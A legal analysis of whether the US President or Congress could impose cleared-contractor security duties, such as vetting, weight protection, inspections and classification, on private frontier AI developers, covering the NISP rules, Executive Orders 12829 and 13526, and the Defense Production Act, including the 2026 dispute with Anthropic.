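# Legal authority to impose cleared-contractor security duties on private AI developers

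## What cleared contractors must do, and why the law is in question for AI developers

Private companies do much of the United States government's secret work, such as designing military radars and writing software for spy satellites. In return for access to classified information, they agree to submit their staff to government vetting, store the information securely, watch for disloyal employees, report leaks, disclose foreign owners and admit inspectors. These cleared-contractor duties are part of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which Executive Order 12829 set up in 1993.

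Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, can do their work without access to classified information, and those that do owe none of these duties. A developer with a classified contract (one that requires access to classified information) owes them for the government's information, not for the commercial model it sells to the public. The legal questions are whether the government could impose the same duties on a company that has never sought access to classified information, and whether the President could do so without Congress.

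### Model weights and the case for guarding them

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies those files and knows the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers combine, can run the model, retrain it and remove any refusals the developer built in, without paying for the original training. The developer keeps its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it has no way to recover the stolen one. People who ask for defence-style protection compare weights to defence secrets for these reasons. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgment.

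Recent cases lend the demand some support. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that five people familiar with the company's practices described controls so loose that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. Mint's *AI national security threat* adds the conviction in January of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither case involved the theft of model weights, so they are better evidence that insiders are a danger than that any model has already leaked. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in defending itself and that its recent actions show the programme is working. Will DePue,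 a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition is the obstacle, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, voluntary measures will stay weak even at companies whose managers take the threat seriously, which makes a rule binding all of them at once more attractive.

### The duties, one by one

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out the duties in detail. It is published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Each contractor answers to one of five agencies: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The duties fall into six categories.

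1. Vetted staff. The overseeing agency, and not the employer, decides who may see classified material. An engineer joining a radar project fills in a long questionnaire about her past, gives her fingerprints and waits for the agency's decision; some agencies add a polygraph. She then signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government, and even so she may open only the files her work requires. Her employer may put forward no more people than the work needs, because the rule forbids building up a reserve of cleared staff.

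2. Controlled access and storage. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, papers go into approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms, and somebody checks at the end of each day that everything is shut. A draughtsman going home passes a notice warning that guards may inspect his bag. A Top Secret document ordinarily carries its own number in a series, appears in a yearly inventory and needs two authorised people to destroy it.

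3. An insider-threat programme. A named senior official must gather and connect signs that an employee may do harm, as the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* provides. Suppose a technician starts copying files from a project he does not work on, which the network team notices, a month after losing a promotion, which only the personnel office knows about. The programme exists so that one person sees both facts.

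4. Incident reporting. The eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* sends different events to different places. Possible espionage or sabotage goes to the FBI in writing. Lost or compromised material goes to the overseeing agency, first in a prompt initial report and later in a final one that names the person responsible and any punishment. Approaches count too: if a stranger at a conference presses a cleared employee about her project, the firm reports the contact even though she told him nothing.

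5. Disclosure of foreign ownership. Contractors file a certificate of their foreign interests and update it when something material changes. If a foreign fund buys a minority stake that carries a seat on the board, the agency may require a security control agreement, under which at least one cleared US citizen from outside the company joins the board. Where a foreign owner controls the firm outright, one remedy is to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans whom the government approves.

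6. Government inspection. The agency reviews each contractor repeatedly, usually with notice but sometimes without. An inspector who turns up unannounced may look into any area or container under the firm's control, including a desk drawer that should hold nothing secret, though the agency must try to avoid needless intrusion into employees' personal effects. Between visits the firm inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so.

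The vetting rule that would trouble an AI company most is that non-citizens, including lawful permanent residents, cannot get an ordinary clearance. An agency may grant a non-citizen a "limited access authorization" in rare circumstances, where the person has unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. Even then, the authorization never covers Top Secret material. The accused OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, was a permanent resident.

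The cleared-contractor rules also suit companies that can confine classified work to one part of the business. Bag inspections, for instance, may take place only where that work is done, and a manufacturer can keep its weapons project in one building and run the rest of the company as it likes. A frontier AI developer can't separate its sensitive work this way, because its researchers work on the model and its engineers serve it to customers. A rule to protect the model's weights could therefore reach much of the workforce.

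### Consent, existing law and new law

A duty of this kind can rest on a company's consent, on a statute or order already in force, or on a new statute. Cleared contractors take on their duties by consent. The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* governs the facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and may do so only if the company needs access to meet a legitimate government requirement. Once cleared, the company may ask for the clearance to end. If it will not follow the rules, the agency can revoke the clearance and take back the classified material. Revocation is a serious penalty for a company that depends on defence work, but it does not penalise a company that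 has none.

The rule covers licences, grants and other agreements as well as contracts, and it also covers classified information that the government gives a contractor outside any of them. In every case, the company has joined the programme and has received or produced something the government classifies. A developer that trains a model on its own computers with its own money has neither joined the programme nor received or produced anything classified.

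Existing law can impose duties on a company that has not agreed to them. Congress has already given the executive branch powers over defence production, exports and certain inventions, and the June 2026 export-control order against the models of Anthropic, another frontier developer, shows that officials are willing to use existing powers on AI models. An executive order must rest on a power granted by Congress or by the Constitution itself. The main question about any given order is therefore usually whether an older statute, which Congress wrote with steel, missiles or foreign trade in mind, also covers the protection of model weights.

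New legislation would remove that difficulty, since Congress could name the companies and specify their duties. Constitutional limits, such as those on restricting speech and taking property, would still apply. Most careful legal analysts expect that a full regime would need Congress. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by a legal research group, covers eleven groups of powers and concludes that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation", though parts of one might be possible without it. But the survey covers the tracking and licensing of AI hardware, model training and model release, which is broader than security. A President who wanted to require only physical security and background checks might find the authority more easily.

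### How far a President may go alone

Two tests govern the answer. The older comes from *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and so prevent a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do it. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately, and courts have since relied on his opinion more than on the Court's own. He sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

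- Where Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its height, because it combines his own authority with everything Congress can delegate.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he must rely on his own constitutional authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the answer depends on circumstances.
- Where he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its lowest, and he prevails only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

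Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on seizing private plants and Truman had followed none of them. The case makes it harder to argue that national security settles the matter. Truman was fighting a war and plausibly feared a shortage in an essential industry, but Jackson still rejected the idea that commanding the armed forces also gives the President command of the nation's industry. But seizing a mill is much more drastic than telling its owner to hire guards and check references, and a modern President would argue that a security order leaves the company in private hands.

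The newer test, the major questions doctrine, governs how judges read the statute that the President or an agency relies on. If the claimed power has vast economic or political significance, the government must show clear authority from Congress, not just ambiguous wording. Under this approach the Court refused to read permission to "waive or modify" financial aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of student debt, or a law on safe working conditions as a power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. The tests work in sequence. If the statute covers the order, the President's power is at its strongest under Jackson's test. If it does not, he has only his own constitutional authority and may also be acting against Congress.

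The Supreme Court most recently addressed both statutory interpretation and emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That 1977 law lets a President "regulate" importation, among other things, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. On February 20, 2026, the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the statute's long list of powers never mentions duties or tariffs, and that the government could not point to any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. In the law's half century, no earlier President had read it to allow tariffs.

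The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it and rejected the argument that emergency statutes are exempt. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The principal dissent, by Justice Kavanaugh with Justices Thomas and Alito, would have made an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts answered that such an exception makes little sense for tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone, but left open whether one might apply to other powers that touch foreign affairs.

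An order to guard model weights raises no revenue, so the argument that won all six votes does not apply to it, and the government would certainly present the order as a defence against foreign spies. Only three justices have rejected a national-security exception to the doctrine, and they did so in a tax case. A challenger could object that using an old statute to run a private company's personnel policy is novel, and novelty weighed heavily with Roberts. Compliance costs would matter too. Roberts listed an earlier case in which "billions of dollars in compliance costs" were at stake, and security rules for a handful of developers might cost less than that or, if they slowed a whole industry, far more. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine will require Congress to act, but they were examining government approval for releasing models and the classification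 of research, both heavier impositions than vetting and locks. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain for a narrow security order.

### The example developer

The example developer is a hypothetical company with one frontier model, no classified contract, and 3,000 staff, a third of whom are not US citizens. Any power the government might use on it raises three questions: whether the power applies to the company, what the government could require it to do, and how a court would rule. The emergency law from the tariff case shows how much the answers can differ.

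IEEPA's powers apply to property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has "any interest". The weights belong to an American company, but a foreign fund may own shares in it, and so may some of the thousand foreign employees, since AI companies often pay partly in stock. A court would have to decide whether owning shares counts as an interest in the weights themselves.

If it does, the statute allows the President to regulate or prohibit the "holding", "use" or "transfer" of that property. A ban on sending the company's weights to a foreign buyer fits those words easily, but a requirement to fingerprint an American researcher in California is much harder to fit. The majority in *Learning Resources* described the statute's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic ones "engaged in foreign commerce", and an American researcher going to work is neither.

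Before the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, LawAI ranked IEEPA among the more promising existing powers, and Mark and Scher wrote that it might support restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so a ban on transfers abroad could well survive in court. An order imposing all six cleared-contractor duties would probably fail, if only because it would depend on reading the statute's words about foreign property to cover whom an American company may hire.

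## Executive Order 12829 and firms with no classified contract

Cleared contractors' security duties come from Executive Order 12829. The manual, forms and inspectors already exist, so a President who could extend them to frontier developers would not need to write new rules. Whether the President can do so depends first on whom the order covers.

### The words of the order

*Executive Order 12829* (1993), whose official text the National Archives publishes with later amendments, sets up a programme "to safeguard Federal Government classified information that is released to contractors, licensees, and grantees". Almost no part of that description fits the example developer.

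The order's phrase "Federal Government classified information" excludes a company's own secrets, however valuable. "Released" describes information that passes from the government to a company, but the government has never held the developer's weights. The NISP rule (32 CFR Part 117) goes a little further, since it also covers classified information that a contractor develops. A contractor that writes a classified report on submarine noise must protect it, even though the government did not supply the text. But the rule's definition of "contractor" covers only organisations that an agency has already found eligible for access to classified information, and the developer is not one of them.

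"Licensees" is the broadest term in the phrase because it covers some companies that sell nothing to the government. A firm with a federal licence to make nuclear fuel may need classified information to run its plant, and if so the programme covers it. The example developer may well hold a federal licence too, perhaps for exporting computer chips. But the order's opening paragraph ties the duties to contracts, licences and grants that "require access to classified information", and an ordinary export licence does not require such access. The NISP rule uses the same test to define a classified contract.

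Two other passages in the order offer little support for extending the programme to firms with no classified contract. The opening paragraph commits the programme to preserving "our Nation's economic and technological interests", which could describe the protection of AI models, but the surrounding sentences are about the harm that redundant and overlapping security requirements do to those interests. The phrase is therefore better evidence for keeping the programme lean than for widening it. The order also allows inspections under a "regulation" as well as under a contract, licence or grant, but the same sentence concerns only the inspection of contractors, licensees and grantees. A regulation can therefore set the terms of an inspection without making more companies subject to one.

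One part of the programme covers companies with no classified contract. Under a scheme added by a 2015 amendment, the Department of Homeland Security shares classified information about cyber threats with companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), the directive that implements the order, limits the scheme to companies that have no other agreement requiring access to classified information and no need to store classified material. Homeland Security might well count a frontier developer as critical infrastructure, since the definition depends on how much damage the loss of a system would do to security, the economy or public health. But an executive of the company must still sign a security agreement, and the resulting duties protect the government's threat reports, not the company's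 model weights.

### How a company joins

Suppose the Navy wants software that can pick out submarines in sonar recordings, and the recordings are secret. The best candidate is a small company with no facility clearance.

The Navy must first have a need that only access to the recordings can meet. Its contracting office then sponsors the company, which it may do as early as the bidding stage. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company must submit business documents, name its senior manager, and appoint US citizens from its staff as security officer and insider-threat official. All of them need clearances. The company must also have been formed under US law, have a record of honest dealing, and be free of foreign control that the government thinks it cannot manage. DCSA's *Facility Clearance Roadmap*, a guide from the Pentagon agency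 that oversees most contractors, gives the key managers until day 45 to submit their applications. DCSA then finishes its own vetting, settles any problem with foreign ownership, and holds an orientation meeting before it issues the clearance.

The company also signs a security agreement, DD Form 441 (Department of Defense, 2020), which is a contract based on "mutual promises". The company promises to run the security controls in the NISP rule, accept government reviews at reasonable intervals, and check that its subcontractors hold clearances. The government promises to mark what is secret, use the least restrictive marking that is adequate, and clear eligible employees who need access. Either side may end the agreement on 30 days' written notice, but its terms continue for as long as the company holds classified information. OMB.report's *Department of Defense Security Agreement*, a record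 of the form, describes it as "a legal basis for imposing" the programme's requirements on eligible contractors.

The company receives its clearance only at that point. The Navy may award the contract earlier, but the company cannot begin the secret part of the work until it is cleared. It also needs separate approval to keep the recordings on its own premises. The agency ends the clearance when the company no longer needs access.

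Officials could not put the example developer through this process against its will. An agency might nominate the company without asking, but the company could decline to send documents, appoint a security officer or sign the form. The agency would then refuse it a clearance, and the rule has no procedure for compelling a company to accept one.

A willing developer might want government help in vetting its staff, since federal investigators can search records that private employers cannot. But nobody could sponsor it for a clearance for that reason, because wanting to protect its own weights is not a government requirement for access. Its best chance might be a cooperative research agreement with a federal laboratory, in which the two sides pool staff and equipment and the government pays the company nothing. If the joint work used secret weapons data to test the model's knowledge, the laboratory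 could sponsor a clearance. The company would then owe cleared-contractor duties for that data.

### Classifying the weights

Officials might try a shortcut. If the government declared the weights secret, the company would be holding classified information whether it liked it or not. The present system of classification comes from Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, which allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold:

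- The official has authority to classify.
- The United States Government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories.
- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Three of these conditions would pose little difficulty. Many officials have the authority to classify information. The categories that can be classified include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities of systems. The damage is easy to describe, since a foreign intelligence service could use a stolen model to search American networks for weaknesses. Model weights count as information even though they are only numbers in a file, because the NISP rule's definition covers documentary material in any physical form.

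The attempt fails the second condition because the example developer's model is an entirely private product. The ownership-or-control test predates 2009, as the earlier *Executive Order 12958* contained it in the same words. The eCFR's *Classification* section of the NISP rule repeats the test and makes it stricter for information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract. The government must own the information at least in part, have produced it or had it produced, or control it. The information must also incorporate classified material to which the contractor already had access.

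A NASA regulation covers a similar case, in which a company shows the agency a sensitive proposal of its own. If NASA declines to support the proposal but thinks it would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", officials should explain to the company why safeguarding would be appropriate (LegalFix, *Proprietary information*). They also tell the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified until another agency gives an opinion, but the rest of the rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile (1979), describes that opinion as "advisory". NASA evidently did not think that handing a document to an agency was enough to put it under the government's control.

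Two other ways around the condition also fail. First, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. A model trained on public text could fit that description, for instance if it can combine scattered facts into a recipe for a toxin, but the compilation must still meet the order's ordinary standards, including the ownership-or-control test. Second, the government has a lesser label for sensitive material, controlled unclassified information, but its definition excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one.

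Obama's order separately forbids classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". The developer could invoke this clause, but it is a weaker defence than the ownership test. It might protect a paper on why large models learn faster than small ones. But the weights of a finished model are a product, and if the model can break into computer networks, they are fairly clearly related to national security.

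### Whether testing, funding or a contract creates control

The government's best argument rests on the word "control", which the order defines as the authority of the agency that originated information, or its successor, to regulate access to that information. Suppose the government pays a fifth of the cost of a training run, keeps a copy of the model in its own laboratory for months of testing, and signs a contract that bars the company from releasing the model without an agency's consent. The government could argue that the company produced the model partly for it, that the laboratory decides who may open the copy, and that the contract lets an agency decide who else receives the weights. Together, these arrangements come close to control in the ordinary sense.

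The developer first answers that the definition concerns the agency that originates the information, and no agency originated these weights. The laboratory does originate its own findings, so it could classify a report that the model had discovered a flaw in naval radios, but it could not use that report to classify the model. The authority to regulate access must also exist before an official classifies the information. If classification could create that authority, an official could bring any private document under government control by classifying it, and the condition would exclude nothing.

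The laboratory's copy is weak evidence that the government could classify the model. An agency decides who may use its copy of a commercial word processor, but that does not let it classify the program and restrict every other customer. Funding is a closer question. Paying part of the bill does not by itself show that the company made the model for the government, but the NISP rule accepts information that the government owns "partially", so a deal that gave an agency even a share in the weights could change the answer.

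The contract is the government's strongest argument, because a veto over who receives the weights is in practice, though not formally, authority to regulate access. A cautious lawyer for the company would not rely on the word "originates" alone to defeat this argument. But the veto exists only because the company agreed to it, so even if the argument succeeds, it gives the government no power over a developer that refuses to sign.

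### Whether a President could rewrite the orders

A President can change Executive Order 12829 or Executive Order 13526 by signing another order. Presidents have amended Executive Order 12829 more than once, and Executive Order 13526 replaced an earlier order on the same subject. A President could delete the ownership condition from Executive Order 13526 and add frontier developers to the list of companies in Executive Order 12829. Agencies would have to follow the new text, but whether a private company would have to obey it depends on the legal authority for the order.

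The National Archives text cites four statutes besides the Constitution, and none of them obviously covers commercial AI. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret whoever creates it, but that category, Restricted Data, has its own limits. The National Security Act and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act mainly concern the government's own security and intelligence agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act is cited because the order sets up a committee. The most relevant provision is the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014), a section of the National Security Act that requires the President to set procedures for access to classified information. Those procedures bind executive branch departments, agencies and offices. The section applies to information that is already classified, and it does not authorise the President to classify what private companies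 make for themselves.

The government would reply that Presidents have long run the classification system with little help from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress has let the executive branch set much of the policy, and a President could present that history as acceptance. But Congress accepted presidential control over the government's own secrets. Where it wanted secrecy for private information, as with nuclear data and certain inventions in patent applications, it passed statutes that define the information and set procedures. Citing Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, a challenger would argue that an executive order imposing secrecy on private AI information without such a statute goes against the implied will of Congress. The government would answer that Congress has been silent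 about AI, which would put the order in Jackson's "zone of twilight".

The challenger has the better case, at least where the order would take away a company's freedom to use and sell its own product. The order would also be hard to enforce, because neither existing order provides for fining an outsider and a President cannot create a new fine or crime without Congress. LawAI's survey of powers is further evidence that this route is weak. It deliberately erred on the side of including too much, and covers even copyright law and the chemical weapons statute, but it lists neither classification nor Executive Order 12829. A survey aimed only at security might have given the order more attention.

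### The example developer, with and without a contract

Without a classified contract, the example developer owes none of the six cleared-contractor duties. The Defense Department may invite it to join the programme, but it may decline. If an official marked the developer's weights Top Secret, the marking would fail the ownership-or-control test. If the marking stood anyway, none of the developer's 3,000 employees would have permission to open the weights they had built, and the thousand who are not citizens could not get ordinary clearances.

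Suppose an intelligence agency hires the same company to adapt its model for sorting intercepted messages. The agency sponsors the company, the company signs the security agreement, and forty engineers obtain clearances. Some duties apply to more than those forty. The company must disclose foreign ownership of the whole firm, and the person with ultimate authority over its operations needs a clearance, which could be a problem if a founder who runs the company is a foreign citizen. Other powerful managers and major shareholders can go without clearances if the agency agrees and the board formally excludes them from classified information.

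The adapted model is classified because the company made it for the government and trained it on intercepts that the agency had released to the company, so the forty engineers must keep it on approved systems. The company finished the commercial model before the contract began. That model contains none of the intercepts and belongs to the company. It is not secret even if most of its numbers are identical to those in the adapted model, just as a newspaper article does not become secret when an intelligence report quotes it. The remaining 2,960 employees can go on working with the commercial weights.

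The company's own conduct could blur this line. If engineers used the intercepts to improve the commercial model, the NISP rule's provisions on derivative classification might apply, since they require contractors to carry over secret markings when they put classified information into a new form. The rule fits documents better than weights, and officials would have to decide how far a model incorporates its training data. The company would be wise to keep the intercepts away from the commercial model. Its own judgment about the commercial weights could also create duties. A cleared contractor that believes something it created outside the contract should be classified must protect it and submit it to an interested agency, which has 30 days to decide under Obama's order. If the company's researchers reached that view about the weights, it would have to protect them temporarily, even though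 the agency could not classify them without some government claim to them.

The security agreement also gives the government some leverage, because a company that signs it accepts later revisions of the NISP rule that the government considers necessary for national security. Officials might try to revise the rule to make every cleared contractor protect its commercial weights as well. Executive Order 12829 authorises a manual for protecting classified information, so the President would probably have to amend the order first. Even then, the company could end the agreement by giving 30 days' notice and returning the intercepts, though it would lose the contract.

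An official could classify the commercial weights themselves if the agency acquired rights in them, for example by buying a share or paying for a new training run whose product it would own. The company would then have to keep the weights from its uncleared staff and ordinary customers. If its income came from selling access to that model, it would have to refuse the deal or charge the government enough to replace the lost business.

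## The Defense Production Act: the 2023 reporting order and the 2026 threat against Anthropic

Cleared contractors take on their security duties by signing an agreement, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President give orders to companies without their consent. Congress passed it during the Korean War, when the government wanted metals and machinery ahead of civilian buyers, and Presidents have since used it for vaccines, minerals and energy. In 2023 President Biden used it to demand information from frontier AI developers, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

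### The powers in the Act

Title I gives the President two powers over companies, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. First, he may require a company to put a contract he thinks necessary for national defence ahead of its other work and, "for the purpose of assuring such priority", to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. Second, he may allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them, on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

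The government routinely uses the priority power. If a circuit board maker has one order from a car company and another from the Navy with a priority rating, called a rated order, it must fill the Navy's first. Subpart 11.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, part of the government's purchasing rules, has two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

Allocation is much rarer. During the Korean War the government used it to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, who found that the government has barely used the power since. The main exception is the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials redirected scarce medical supplies.

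Title VII also lets the President demand reports, records and sworn testimony, and inspect premises, under section 705. Section 708 lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among competing companies for national defence, and gives those who follow an agreement a defence against antitrust claims. Frontier developers could use section 708 to adopt a common standard for protecting model weights without fear that prosecutors would treat it as collusion. That would partly answer the complaint that competition stops any one company from slowing down for security, though a developer that preferred speed could stay out.

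### National defence and the expiry date

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the current definition of national defence covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and anything directly related to these. It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which Congress added in 2003.

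The definition does not mention AI, but the government could easily fit frontier models into it. The armed forces buy such models, and a stolen model that can break into computer networks threatens the infrastructure that the definition covers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense", though his complaint is about subsidies. The definition's breadth does not itself authorise a security order, because the definition describes the purposes that the President may pursue without adding to his powers. Even if the government shows that guarding model weights serves national defence, it must still find a power in the Act that lets it require this.

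Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. The law that ended the lapse extended it only to January 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a second extension, to September 30. Congress then extended it to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In early December the White House budget office prepared for another stopgap to March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The September law extended the Act in a separate section, so a further extension would presumably need one too.

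If the Act lapses again, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they may still place orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. The section 708 power to make voluntary agreements would survive, since the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions that do not expire. It is less clear whether the section 705 power to demand information would survive, because the section's own text continues that power for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service does not list it among those provisions.

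H.R. 7688, a pending bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to 2031. It would also limit the Act's main powers, the Title I priority powers, to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August. Representative Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the same legislation to the House's annual defence bill.

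### The reporting order of 2023

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were building, or planned to build, very large AI models. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, along with the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting those weights.

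The 2023 order required developers to disclose their security measures but did not require them to have any. A developer that kept its model weights on an unsecured server could comply by reporting that to Commerce. If a report alarmed officials, they could not use the order to make the company change anything. The duty might still have improved security a little, because executives who must describe their company's defences to the government have a reason to find out what they are.

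Rozenshtein points out that Biden used the information power in Title VII and did not use Title I. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Companies above the threshold would report quarterly on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions, including questions about security, within 30 days.

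Republicans called the use of the Act "overreach". The legal objection starts from section 705, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, which allows the President to seek only information necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Biden had not issued any rated order to AI developers or allocated anything to them, so a critic could say that there was nothing to enforce. The government relied on a sentence that Congress added in 2003, which lets the President gather information for "industry studies" of whether American industry can support national defence. Frontier AI plainly matters to defence, but a study normally ends with a finding, and the proposed reports had no end date. A more ordinary example is the survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing, which the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced in November 2026,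 according to Newsroom America.

Developers also worried that the reports would give one government office a description of how every company guards its weights, making that office a target for foreign spies. Section 705 makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential answers, but the President can allow disclosure if he decides that secrecy harms national defence.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule, so courts never had to decide whether section 705 supported it. Rozenshtein thinks the order still serves as a precedent that makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

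### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth had directed that every Defense Department AI contract allow "any lawful use". He warned that the Act would let the government compel Anthropic to provide its technology without the restrictions.

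Rozenshtein, writing the next day, argued that the answer depends on what the government orders. The easiest demand to defend is for the Pentagon to get the same product as everyone else, but sooner. The priority power covers such an order, and agencies already use that power to buy software.

An order to drop the contractual restrictions is more doubtful. The government would argue that it wants the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service, so an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. The difference matters because Commerce's regulations let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can direct otherwise, and the government could also turn to the allocation power, which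 has open-ended language about conditions. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied the Act's application to AI, thinks that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

An order requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal emergency officials have long claimed that the Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily supply, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The major questions doctrine supports the same reading. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology, which could cover retraining.

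Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The government would start from a stronger position with Anthropic because the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion, while the FBI relied on a procedural statute that fills gaps in court powers. Anthropic could also argue that choosing how to train a model is a form of editorial judgement protected by the First Amendment. Courts have not settled that question.

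Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to obey a formal order under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and to immediately ask a court to pause it. Baker points out that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power might exist. Hegseth may have been counting on this too, and the Pentagon later pressured Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. The threat is therefore poor evidence of what the Act allows.

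### Security terms in a priority order

Hegseth's demands concerned how the military could use the model. A President worried about theft would instead want security measures, which would raise the same questions about existing and new products. For example, the Pentagon might send a developer a rated order for access to its model, with a clause requiring vetted staff and guarded rooms wherever anyone handles the weights.

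The government would start from the word "performance". Performing a contract means meeting its terms, and a defence buyer has good reason to want security terms. The government could add that the security clause must cover the whole company, because the Pentagon's service and the commercial one run on the same model weights. A thief who copies the weights from a commercial server can study the military's model at leisure and look for ways to fool it.

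The company has a strong argument under the statute. The President may require a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority for the government's order over others, and vetting a researcher does not get the model's answers to the Pentagon any sooner. The company could also invoke the regulation that lets it refuse orders for services it does not perform, since it sells access to a model and has never sold a vetted workforce, though Commerce can set that protection aside.

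The priority power also excludes "contracts of employment". Congress presumably wanted to stop Presidents from drafting workers into factories, so the exclusion does not by itself forbid a security clause. But a judge deciding whether Title I covers a company's hiring would notice that Congress mentioned employment only to exclude it.

A narrower clause would have a much better chance. Some customers pay for a separate copy of a model that runs on isolated servers. If a developer already offers that service, the Pentagon could demand priority for it on the usual security terms, and the order would look like any other rated purchase. The more of the company's other operations the clause covers, the more it resembles regulation through a purchase order.

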